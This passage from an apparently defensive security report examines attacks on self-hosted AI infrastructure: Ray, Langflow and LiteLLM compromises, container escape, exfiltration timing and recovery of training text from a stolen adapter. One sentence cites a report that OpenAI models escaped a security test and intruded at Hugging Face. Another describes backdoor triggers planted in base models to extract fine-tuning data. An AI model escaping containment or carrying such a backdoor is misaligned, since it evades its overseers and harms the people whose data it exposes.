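Ray's users submit jobs through a web interface, and Ray starts each job wherever processors or GPUs are free. In 2023 the security company Bishop Fox, among others, reported that anyone who could reach this interface could submit a job without logging in. The report was assigned the identifier CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale, which develops Ray, fixed several other reported flaws but disputed this one.

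Anyscale argued that Ray exists to run its users' code, so anyone who can submit a job can run code by definition. Its documentation told operators to keep Ray inside a strictly controlled network. Requiring a login would not protect against a malicious job from a legitimate user, because Ray does not isolate jobs from the machines they run on. On this view, an exposed cluster is the operator's mistake, like a database left open to the internet.

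Critics point out that operators often set up Ray for an experiment and later connect it to real data without returning to the security page. A login would not contain a malicious colleague, but it would stop a stranger who found the port. The dispute also made the problem harder to notice because some scanners leave out disputed CVEs, so an operator with an open cluster could still get a clean scan report.

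In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had been using Ray's open interface since at least September 2023. Oligo named the campaign ShadowRay and found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the GPUs and could collect passwords and keys from the jobs' settings. Ray is designed to distribute programs across a cluster, so they needed no special technique to spread the mining software.

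Oligo described a second campaign in November 2025. The attackers again submitted jobs through the open interface, and used compromised clusters to find and attack others. They limited their mining software's processor use, which made it harder to notice. Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The count covers all exposed servers, whether or not they were compromised, and may include decoys and short-lived machines. Even so, many operators were clearly running Ray outside the trusted network it was designed for.

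The assumption could fail even on a laptop that accepted no outside connections. Through a separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, a malicious web page could use a developer's own browser to send a job to Ray on the same machine, so the attack came from inside the network boundary. Ray had a check to block requests from browsers, but in Firefox and Safari a page could disguise them.

Ray 2.52, released in November 2025, fixed the browser flaw and added a login based on a shared token. The developers left the login off by default and still advised operators to isolate the network. Anyscale thus conceded the critics' practical point without abandoning its view of what Ray is for. The hospital group should turn on the token login and confirm that Ray refuses a job without the token. The token does not distinguish between users, so radiology and oncology would still need separate clusters if they must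 not be able to read each other's data.

### Langflow: attacks within a day

A workflow builder lets staff join ready-made steps, such as a document search and a call to a model, by drawing lines between boxes. In Langflow, each box is a Python component whose code users can edit. The server stores the passwords and keys the components need, so a single installation may have access to a vector database, a mail server and several models.

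Langflow users can make a workflow public, for example to offer a chatbot to people without accounts. A visitor's request should only start the stored workflow. Before version 1.9.0, the endpoint for public workflows also accepted a replacement workflow in the request and ran the Python code in it, so anyone who could reach the endpoint could run their own code on the server without logging in (CVE-2026-33017).

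The advisory appeared on 17 March 2026. Sysdig, which also ran the LMDeploy decoy, recorded the first attacks on its Langflow decoys about 20 hours later, although no exploit code was public. Some attackers then searched for stored passwords and keys. This evidence also comes from decoys rather than real victims. A hospital that updates weekly would still have been several days too late if its server was open to the internet.

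A year earlier, the developers had fixed a similar flaw, CVE-2025-3248, by requiring a login. In that case, an endpoint meant to check whether a component's code was valid also ran part of the code. They could not require a login for the public endpoint, because it was meant for visitors without accounts. The lasting fix is for that endpoint to run only the stored workflow, since visitors have no reason to send their own.

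Attackers have targeted Kestra, which schedules and runs workflows, as well as Langflow. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that CISA added Kestra to the KEV catalogue in September, along with LiteLLM and Starlette.

A hospital can reduce the risk by building workflows on one server and running them on another. Staff can design and test each workflow on the first server, which holds only invented records and keys with limited permissions. Doctors then use the finished workflow on the second server, where a proxy blocks the addresses for editing workflows and submitting code. The second server still needs updates, because the Langflow flaw was in an address that ordinary visitors had to be able to reach.

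## Malicious package releases

Attackers could exploit LiteLLM's software flaws only if they could connect to a gateway, but a malicious release needs no such connection because the operator installs it. An attacker typically steals a developer's credentials, adds malware to a widely trusted package and publishes it as an ordinary update. The malware runs with the permissions the operator gave the package.

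A firewall that blocks incoming connections does not stop a malicious package, because the hospital's own machine connects to PyPI to download it and the malware opens another outgoing connection to send away what it has stolen. A vulnerability scanner is little help in the first hours after the release, because nobody has reported the malware yet.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The LiteLLM compromise of 24 March 2026 began with Trivy, the scanner mentioned earlier as a way to list packages. Aqua Security (2026), which develops Trivy, dates the first break-in to late February, when attackers used a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system to extract a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some that the attackers could still use.

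On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy version, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, to malware. A project that selected an old version by one of these tags would therefore have run the attackers' code. Pinning the component to a commit, as one can with a model repository, would have protected the project. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), version 0.69.4 was available for about three hours and the altered tags for about 12 hours.

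LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their release process. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim of TeamPCP's ongoing supply* explains that their script always installed the newest version without checking its hash. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) adds that every step ran in one shared environment on the build service CircleCI. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and to container registries, so the malicious version of Trivy could read them. The developers could have prevented the theft by pinning Trivy to a known safe version or by running the scan away from the publishing credentials.

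LiteLLM's account gives no date for the theft. If the script fetched 0.69.4, it was probably during the three hours on 19 March, five days before the attackers used the credentials. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* starts instead from the altered trivy-action tags, which is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that ran entirely on CircleCI.

### What versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 did

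The attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. They bypassed LiteLLM's GitHub repository, so someone reviewing the public source would not have found the malicious code.

In LiteLLM 1.82.7, the malware was in the file that runs the gateway and started only when a program imported that file, so it did not affect developers who used LiteLLM only as a library for calling models. Version 1.82.8 had the same malware in that file and also included a file called litellm_init.pth.

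Python reads the .pth files in its package folder every time it starts. These files normally list extra folders to search for packages, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with "import". The malware could therefore run whenever a Python program started in that installation, even one that never used LiteLLM. If a researcher at the hospital had installed LiteLLM 1.82.8 alongside the training software, opening a notebook would have been enough to run the malware.

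FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* describes the malware as running during installation. But pip is already running when it writes the .pth file, so the code would normally run when the next Python process starts, which on a build machine may be only seconds later.

The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, settings files, command histories, cryptocurrency wallets and environment variables, where many programs keep their API keys. It encrypted the data and, in 1.82.8, sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) adds that if the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it read all the secrets stored in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on every machine. An attacker could therefore have reached the hospital's inference servers and vector database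 from one infected container, if they ran in the same cluster and the credential allowed it.

### Discovery and removal

A mistake in the malware exposed it. The .pth file started a second Python process, which read the same .pth file and started a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory.

This happened to Callum McMahon, an engineer at the AI company FutureSearch, which published a timeline in *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). At 10:58 a plugin in McMahon's code editor downloaded LiteLLM as a dependency. By 11:09 about 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop, and McMahon forced it to restart. McMahon investigated with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which at first wrongly blamed a fault in its own tools. They found the malicious file at 11:40. At 11:58 McMahon downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI, confirmed that it was still infected and alerted PyPI's security team.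 Without the runaway processes, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

Reports differ on how long the two versions were available:

| Account | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Dholakia and Jaffer, for LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch, follow-up analysis | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best source for the timeline, because PyPI's staff removed the packages and hold the download records. It puts the first report of the malware 1 hour and 19 minutes after the 10:39 upload, at 11:58, exactly when McMahon sent the warning. PyPI quarantined the packages 1 hour and 12 minutes later, at about 13:10. McMahon's test also supports this timeline, because McMahon could not have downloaded the malware at 11:58 if PyPI had blocked it at 11:25, the time given in FutureSearch's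 later analysis.

The download counts are compatible once the times are corrected, at about 1,000 downloads a minute from FutureSearch's figure and about 780 from PyPI's. LiteLLM's developers worked with PyPI to delete the packages by 16:00, and they advise users to check anything installed between 10:39 and 16:00. An operator should use that longer period, since checking a few extra installations takes little effort.

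### Poisoned AI packages before and after March

In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's nightly test builds needed a package of that name from PyTorch's own server, but pip chose the copy on PyPI. The malware could steal SSH keys and other files from the home folders of people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December. It sent the data inside DNS queries, the lookups that turn domain names into network addresses, so blocking ordinary web traffic would not have stopped the theft.

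In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. They exploited a weakness in its automated build process, which then published versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 containing a cryptocurrency miner. A few days later, they used a PyPI token that the developers had not revoked to publish two more malicious versions.

The March 2026 campaign continued beyond LiteLLM. On 27 March, attackers published malicious versions of Telnyx, a telephony package. Datadog Security Labs attributes both the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks to a group called TeamPCP. PyPI quarantined the Telnyx releases automatically after reports from trusted users, but this took 3 hours and 42 minutes. On 11 May, researchers found malware in version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for calling Mistral's models. The malware ran when a program imported the package. Dholakia and Jaffer explain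 that LiteLLM was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly, without the package.

### LiteLLM's own pipeline in October

LiteLLM was compromised again on 21 October 2026. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at the company accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but did not revoke it.

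On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into the tool, which ran AI agents that proposed code changes. The tool held a GitHub token with all the permissions of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker then added build jobs to internal projects to extract more secrets, including two engineers' tokens.

The attacker tried to change the release system to take its code from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved and used the owner's token to force it through. Publishing a release normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule that week to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Wang acknowledges that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule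 anyway.

The malicious version, 1.107.0, appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM's staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and had it frozen by 13:23, but did not remove the infected container images until 14:20. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the images appeared under general labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" as well as under the version number. The malware again used a .pth file. It also took the keys to model providers from the gateway's database.

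After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers started signing their container images and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived ones tied to an approved build process. FutureSearch argued that this feature would have prevented the March attack, which is plausible because those attackers uploaded their files from outside the build process. But LiteLLM said that in October its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so a hospital that checked the signature would have found it valid.

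The Trivy, Ultralytics and October LiteLLM attacks all involved a credential that remained valid after an earlier exposure. Replacing most exposed credentials may therefore give little protection, since an attacker may need only one.

### Confirmed and claimed losses

LiteLLM's developers are the best-documented victims of the Trivy attack. Attackers stole their publishing credentials and used them. The March LiteLLM release is confirmed to have infected McMahon's laptop. The laptop held SSH keys, Google Cloud credentials and database passwords, but the malware may have crashed it before sending them. FutureSearch reports minimal damage and no leak of user data.

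The October attack left stronger evidence of theft. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals use such access to run models at the victim's expense. Replacing the credentials the next day would have been too late. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

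Larger figures need more caution. Some reports say the March attackers stole 500,000 credentials. PyPI's report gives no count, and its download records could not supply one, because one download may expose dozens of credentials or none. Only the attackers, or someone with access to the data they received, could have counted the stolen credentials, so the figure is an unverified claim. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives a total of 434,000 affected software pipelines, but the OECD labels the summary as AI-generated, so it is weak evidence for either number.

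The reported breach at Mercor, a supplier of AI training data, may be an example of the harm that would worry the hospital group most, a leak of training data. The LiteLLM malware was built to collect credentials rather than datasets, so an intruder would normally have had to use a stolen credential to reach the company's stored data. Showing that LiteLLM caused such a leak would require evidence that the company installed a malicious version and that an intruder used a credential stolen by the malware to access the data.

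### Which installations were safe

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. FutureSearch found that 2,054 (88%) of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend directly on LiteLLM allowed at least one of the malicious March versions. Someone could therefore have installed the malware without knowing that their software used LiteLLM.

| Installation | March | October |
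|---|---|---|
| Newest version from PyPI, installed while the malware was available | Exposed | Exposed |
| Older version fixed by a lock file | Safe | Safe |
| Official container image labelled "latest", downloaded while the malware was available | Safe | Exposed |
| Build without internet access, using packages stored earlier | Safe | Safe |

The official image was safe in March because its developers had pinned its dependencies and did not install LiteLLM from the compromised PyPI packages. These measures gave no protection in October because the attacker controlled the process that built the image. An operator who had pinned an older image by its hash would have been safe both times.

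A lock file protects only the program it belongs to. McMahon's main project was safe because it required a LiteLLM version below 1.77.3, but the editor plugin on the same laptop had its own packages and no such limit. A hospital that locks its gateway's dependencies also has to consider the tools its developers use, especially on machines that hold production credentials.

Building without internet access protects against malicious releases only if the stored packages are clean. Many organisations run an internal package server that automatically fetches new releases from PyPI, and such a server would have passed on the malware. A server that held only staff-approved versions, or delayed new releases by even one day, would have blocked both attacks.

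Staying on an old version can leave other flaws unpatched. LiteLLM 1.82.6 contained no malware, but it had the flaw that let any logged-in user run code on the gateway. Operators who avoided the March attack by staying on 1.82.6 still had to upgrade to 1.83.0, released six days later, to fix that flaw.

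## What an intruder can take and what intruders have taken

Suppose an intruder uses a malicious model, an open message port or a poisoned package to run code in the container that holds the hospital group's vLLM server. The code has vLLM's permissions, so the damage depends largely on the access staff gave the container.

### From one container to the rest of the system

A container is a group of processes that has its own files and network address but shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, with other containers. Staff mount the folder with the base weights and the adapter into the vLLM container because vLLM has to load them. If the mount is read-only, an intruder in the container can't change the files but can still copy them. Malicious code that runs inside the vLLM process, as in the pickle attacks, can also read the prompts and retrieved passages in memory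 and record new ones as they arrive.

Environment variables, the settings a program receives at start-up, might hold vLLM's API key and a Hugging Face token. By default, Kubernetes also gives each container a token for the cluster's control interface. This token normally permits very little, but staff sometimes extend its rights to get a tool working and never reduce them.

The container's network access may be more useful to the intruder than its files. By default, Kubernetes lets every container connect to every other. If the group's Milvus database still had the flaw on port 9091, the intruder could use the vLLM container to copy all 10 million passages from the database, even though vLLM never needs to connect to it.

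The intruder needs a container escape, a way to run code on the host outside the container, to reach everything else on the machine. Wiz described one in July 2025 that used a flaw (CVE-2025-23266) in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to NVIDIA GPUs. While a container starts, the toolkit runs helper programs on the host as root. One helper accepted environment variables from the container's image, including one that can make a program load extra code from a file. An attacker who prepared the image could set that variable and include the file, and the helper would run the attacker's code as root.

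NVIDIA gave the flaw a severity score of 9.0 and fixed it in version 1.17.8. All earlier versions are affected, but those before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one optional mode. The flaw works only while a container starts from an image the intruder controls, so an intruder already inside the running vLLM container could not use it directly. They would also need a credential for starting new containers, or a way to alter the image that staff deploy next. After escaping, the intruder could read the files, memory and keys of every container on the host. If radiology and oncology shared a GPU server, a break-in at one department would also expose the other's data.

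An intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 went through similar stages. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a machine in the company's data-processing pipeline by using a template in a configuration file and a dataset loader that accepted remote code. These closely resemble unsafe chat templates and trust_remote_code. The intruder then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) attributes the intrusion to OpenAI models that had escaped from a security test.

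Hugging Face found that the intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with public models. The disclosure shows how quickly an intruder can use credentials from one processing machine to enter several clusters. It is not evidence about the NVIDIA flaw, because it does not explain how the intruder got from the first process to the whole machine.

### How long a copy takes

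Sending S bytes over a connection that carries r bits per second takes

t = 8S / r

seconds, ignoring overhead. The base model's 140 GB come to 1.12 trillion bits. The table compares this with the group's other files, assuming 1,200 bytes of text per passage, 4,000 bytes per letter and as many letters as in the Erlangen study.

| What the intruder copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
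| Base weights | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| 10 million embeddings | 41 GB | 5.5 minutes | 3.8 days |
| Text of 10 million passages | 12 GB | 1.6 minutes | 27 hours |
| The group's adapter | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 2.2 hours |
| A smaller adapter, of lower rank | 200 MB | 1.6 seconds | 27 minutes |
| 14,479 training letters | 58 MB | 0.5 seconds | 8 minutes |

An intruder might choose the slower rate because the traffic would be hard to notice, since many video calls use more than 1 Mbit/s. A full gigabit per second for 19 minutes would probably stand out on a graph of the hospital's traffic. At the slower rate, staff would have almost two weeks to discover a theft of the base weights before it finished, but less than half an hour for the smaller adapter.

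An intruder can shorten these times by shrinking the data before sending it. Text often compresses to a third of its size or less. Weights compress poorly, but a thief who accepts a somewhat worse model can round them to four bits each, which reduces 140 GB to 35 GB and the transfer time from 13 days to about three.

Because the base model is public, the hospital group's secrets are the adapter and the documents, and these are also easier to remove. Merging the adapter into the base model would not change this much. An intruder could subtract the public weights from the merged ones,

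W′ − W₀ = BA,

and recover the adapter's contribution apart from rounding errors. The intruder could do this on the hospital's own machines, split the result back into two thin matrices and send out only those. An organisation that trained a large model from scratch is in a different position, because its secret is the full 140 GB and the size offers some protection.

### Recovering training text from stolen weights

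An intruder who steals the patient letters can read them, but one who steals only the adapter has to get the text out of the model. Researchers have found that success at this varies widely.

With the weights, a thief does not have to ask the model for thousands of answers and look for something familiar. The thief can calculate the probability of any passage directly. For a passage of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, that follows a known beginning c, it is

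P(x | c) = P(x₁ | c) · P(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The paper calculated this from token probabilities: a 50-token passage has a probability of one half if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 98.6%. Even the largest models had memorised little of most books in the study. Models remember repeated text better, and copies of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while a patient letter normally appears in the training data once.

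Research on medical models is closer to the hospital's case. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) examined several ways of training models further on medical text, including fine-tuning on more than 13,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven health system. The models memorised training text under every method, at higher rates than earlier studies had reported for general text. Lehman, Jain and colleagues had a more reassuring result in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), where simple methods of linking patients' names to their conditions recovered almost nothing useful. But BERT fills gaps in text rather than writing it, so the result may not apply to a model that drafts letters.

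*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA led to much less memorisation than full fine-tuning. This helps the hospital group, but a model trained on thousands of letters could still have memorised some of them.

A thief who has the adapter can also compare it with the public base model:

S(x) = log P_adapted(x) − log P_base(x).

A stock phrase such as "we thank you for the referral" is likely under both models and gets a low score. If a sentence about a named patient has a probability of one in a million under the base model and one in a hundred with the adapter, its score is about 9.2. The thief could use the scores to test guesses, for example by checking which of ten diagnoses scores highest for a known patient. A high score is only a clue, because the model may have learned a general pattern from similar patients. Still, a correct guess about one diagnosis could harm a patient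 even if the thief never recovers a whole letter.

*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that requires only querying a fine-tuned model, without access to its weights. The publisher of a base model could train a hidden trigger into it, then use the trigger to extract training prompts after someone else fine-tunes the model. In a realistic setting, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 training prompts word for word. The hospital group therefore has a reason to care who published its base model, even if the files contain no malicious code. It should also protect the adapter as carefully as the letters, since nobody can yet tell it which letters a thief could recover.

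### What the exposure counts measure

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* is the source of a frequently quoted count of exposed servers for self-hosted models. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, searched for Ollama servers over 293 days and found 175,108 hosts. They saw 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, were each observed more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

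The total covers everything that was reachable at some point in almost ten months. Home internet connections often change address, so the same computer may be counted several times. The persistent core is a better guide to how many servers stay online.

The total also doesn't show who owns the servers. In one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed telecom networks, which include home connections. In another, large cloud companies and telecom or residential networks each had 32%. Between 16% and 19% had no label, depending on the method. SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling. Ollama lists tool calling as a feature of the model, whether or not the operator has connected any tools, so SentinelLABS goes too far in treating it as a sign that the hosts are connected to other software.

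*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints in September 2026. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which rejects visitors without credentials before the program answers. The other 98% were not necessarily open, because many web applications show everyone a page and ask for a password there. There may also be fewer machines than endpoints, because an endpoint is usually one port at one address and a machine can have several.

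Neither figure is a count of vulnerable company servers. To count those, researchers would have to establish who owns each machine, which version it runs and whether the vulnerable feature is on. An Ollama server open to the internet may have no software flaw and may belong to a student. The hospital group's servers would appear in neither count because a firewall hides them from the internet, but an intruder on a ward computer might be able to reach them.

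A port that responds is not enough to confirm that a model server is open. In *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) checked whether a port responded, then whether the response matched a known program, and finally whether the program returned a model's name. They confirmed one open Ollama server among 281.9 million devices on the edges of IPv6 networks. Most of the devices were routers, so this does not mean that exposed model servers are rare. The security company Intruder sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model, and 31% replied without requiring a login. Some of the others may have required one, and some may have been switched off or too slow.

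Rapid7's scan of 10 November 2026 looked for signs of outsiders on open Ollama servers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that 4,209 of 7,675 servers, or 54.8%, had such signs in their lists of models. Germany had the most open servers, with 1,306. On 3,091 servers, the list contained markers that strangers apparently used to label machines they had tested, and 1,817 servers had loaded a model from a bare network address. Loading a model this way shows whoever controls the address that the server accepts commands and can connect to the outside.

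On 55 servers, the names contained coded paths to files such as password lists and Amazon cloud settings. These paths are evidence of attempts to obtain the files, but Rapid7 could not tell whether any succeeded. The method resembles an attack on an old flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.34, but the scan did not show which versions were running. Cornelißen also warns of a newer flaw, CVE-2026-7482, that lets strangers read parts of the memory of Ollama versions before 0.17.1. About 28% of the open servers had an embedding model, and Rapid7 suspects that many of those servers are connected to internal documents. This is plausible, but a listed embedding model does not prove that a server is connected to any documents.

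### Known attacks, sorted by result

| Result | Example | How the attackers got in |
|---|---|---|
| Mining | LiteLLM gateways | Flaws in LiteLLM and Starlette |
| Stolen computing time | Operation Bizarre Bazaar | Servers without a login |
| Stolen credentials | LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 | Malicious packages |
| Stolen data | Uber, Cursor and Notion, through Fireworks AI | Credentials and systems at a supplier |
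| Stolen weights | Customers of Fireworks AI | Credentials and systems at a supplier |

An intruder with no interest in the victim's data can still make money from a hijacked GPU by mining cryptocurrency. The ShadowRay attackers did this on Ray clusters. Microsoft's researchers described another case, in which attackers combined CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM with CVE-2026-48710, the Starlette flaw found during the audit of vLLM. Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* reports that the attackers installed the XMRig miner and also took API keys. An operator who finds a miner should therefore assume that the intruder copied the keys too. The case is also strong evidence that attackers exploit flaws in the libraries beneath AI software.

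Attackers can also steal computing time by selling access to the model, known as LLMjacking. The group behind Operation Bizarre Bazaar needed no software flaw to do this. It searched the internet for Ollama, vLLM and similar servers that required no login, tested the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount, according to a Pillar Security investigation reported by The Hacker News.

Intruders who steal access to commercial models can run up large bills quickly. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day and up to $1 million in total at some organisations, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). A hospital that runs a local model on its own GPUs would not receive such a bill for that model, but its doctors would have to wait while intruders used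 the machines. If the hospital's gateway also held keys to commercial models, intruders could still use them to run up charges.

**Credentials.** The malicious LiteLLM releases collected credentials, and the attacker was testing stolen ones within hours of the October release. Thieves can use credentials found in prompts just as quickly. Dragos, an industrial security company, planted unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November 2026 and waited for someone to use them. Each link or credential appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it showed that someone had read that prompt.

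Intruders copied prompts inside three companies that host models from mid-July or earlier, and none of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In some cases the intruders tried a planted Amazon key within hours, listed the account's storage and attempted to create new users to keep access. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) adds that some of the stolen prompts carried a setting meant to prevent storage.

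Some of the stolen data came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the thief was probably copying traffic as it entered the provider's system. In the hospital group's system, traffic enters through the reverse proxy or the gateway. An intruder there could collect every doctor's questions without touching the inference server, and a rule that deletes chats after 30 days would not help. The Dragos findings concern commercial hosts, and they show what an intruder can collect at that point rather than how one might get into a hospital.

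**Data.** In October 2026, attackers twice broke into Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. In the first attack, discovered on 6 October, they misused the company's internal credentials. In the second, they went through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The breaches affected several customers. Uber reported that attackers had taken driver licence details, and state filings so far cover nearly 7,900 people, according to *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI* (Stan, 2026). The attackers used Fireworks' own valid credentials to read the data in a cloud environment that Uber built for Fireworks, and Uber's alerts did not go off.

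Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that nobody had removed credentials from these records, and that the credentials led to a tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. Hospital chat logs could also contain passwords if staff paste them into questions. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that the exposed data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces, and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them. The text of an unlabeled transcript can still identify a person.

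Fireworks is also the clearest recent case involving model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of accounts. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models as unfinished weights and adds that Fireworks found no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. For a customer fine-tuning a model on private text, unfinished weights could carry much the same risk as a finished adapter.

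Some earlier leaks of weights had other causes. In 2022 intruders got into NovelAI's code repositories, and its image-generation models then appeared online. In 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a compressed version of one of Mistral's language models.

There is no known public case of an intruder stealing model weights through a flaw in an open-source dependency. Such a theft is possible, since SGLang's transfer function would have sent the weights to a stranger on request. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because staff may not notice someone copying a 1 GB adapter, and victims often have no legal duty to report stolen weights as they do for personal data. But most self-hosted models are free to download, so thieves usually have more to gain from keys, computing time and documents.

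## Tracking, checking and updating dependencies

The hospital group could close many of the routes described so far by installing updates, but its staff first have to know that the affected programs are on their machines. Staff list the components, match the list against advisories, decide which flaws matter, test the fixed version, install it and verify the result. Each update changes the list, so they then repeat these steps.

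### Listing the components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a system. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with partner agencies in the US and abroad, sets out the information it should contain. A shortened entry for the hospital's inference server might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
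| Name and version | vllm 0.14.0 |
| Producer | vLLM project |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/vllm@0.14.0 |
| Hash | SHA-256, then 64 characters |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 |
| Depends on | fastapi, xgrammar, opencv-python-headless, torch and others |
| Generation context | After build |

A scanner uses the identifier to look the component up in a vulnerability database. The last field gives the stage at which the list was made, which matters because a list made from source code, before the build, cannot include anything the build adds.

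The entry names OpenCV but not the video decoder inside it. CISA's document asks for every component at any depth, so a complete SBOM would list the decoder. To include it, the tool that generates the SBOM has to recognise the decoder in a compiled file. The entry also doesn't show copied code, such as the messaging code that SGLang's developers adapted from vLLM. CISA considers copied code effectively a dependency and suggests listing it as a separate local version of the original project, which is possible only if someone knows about the copying.

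Model files may be missing too, because an SBOM may leave out files that are not code. A chat template could be left out for this reason, even though a malicious one can run commands. In May, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published additional minimum elements for AI systems, which the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains add components such as models and datasets to ordinary software. The hospital can start by listing each model's repository, its exact commit and a hash of every file.

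CISA's document says that if a component is not listed in an SBOM, the recipient should be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component does not affect them. For an inference server, that conclusion is unsafe unless someone has also searched the compiled files for the component.

### From a match to a decision

A scanner would match vLLM 0.14.0 to CVE-2026-22778, a flaw that let attackers take over the server with a malicious video, because the fix came in 0.14.1. The scanner would have found no match if the advisory had named only the video decoder. A match also depends on the advisory's version range, which was incomplete for ZenML and several other projects.

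Some suppliers publish a VEX statement, a machine-readable notice of whether a flaw affects their product. Such a statement can report, for example, that the faulty code is unreachable, as Red Hat found when it assessed Starlette in one of its products. This can save an operator a good deal of work, but the statement describes the product as shipped, and the operator may have changed the settings.

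CISA's June directive helps operators decide how soon to act. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), they have to answer only one of the directive's four questions, the one about public exposure, because CISA publishes the answers to the other three for every CVE. In a first analysis at one large agency, 1% of the findings needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

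When assessing exposure, a hospital should ask whether anyone who should not control the server can send it the harmful input. Checking only whether someone outside the organisation's network can reach the machine is too narrow, because an intruder on a ward computer is already inside the network, and a patient's referral letter can end up in a prompt.

### Hashes, provenance and signatures

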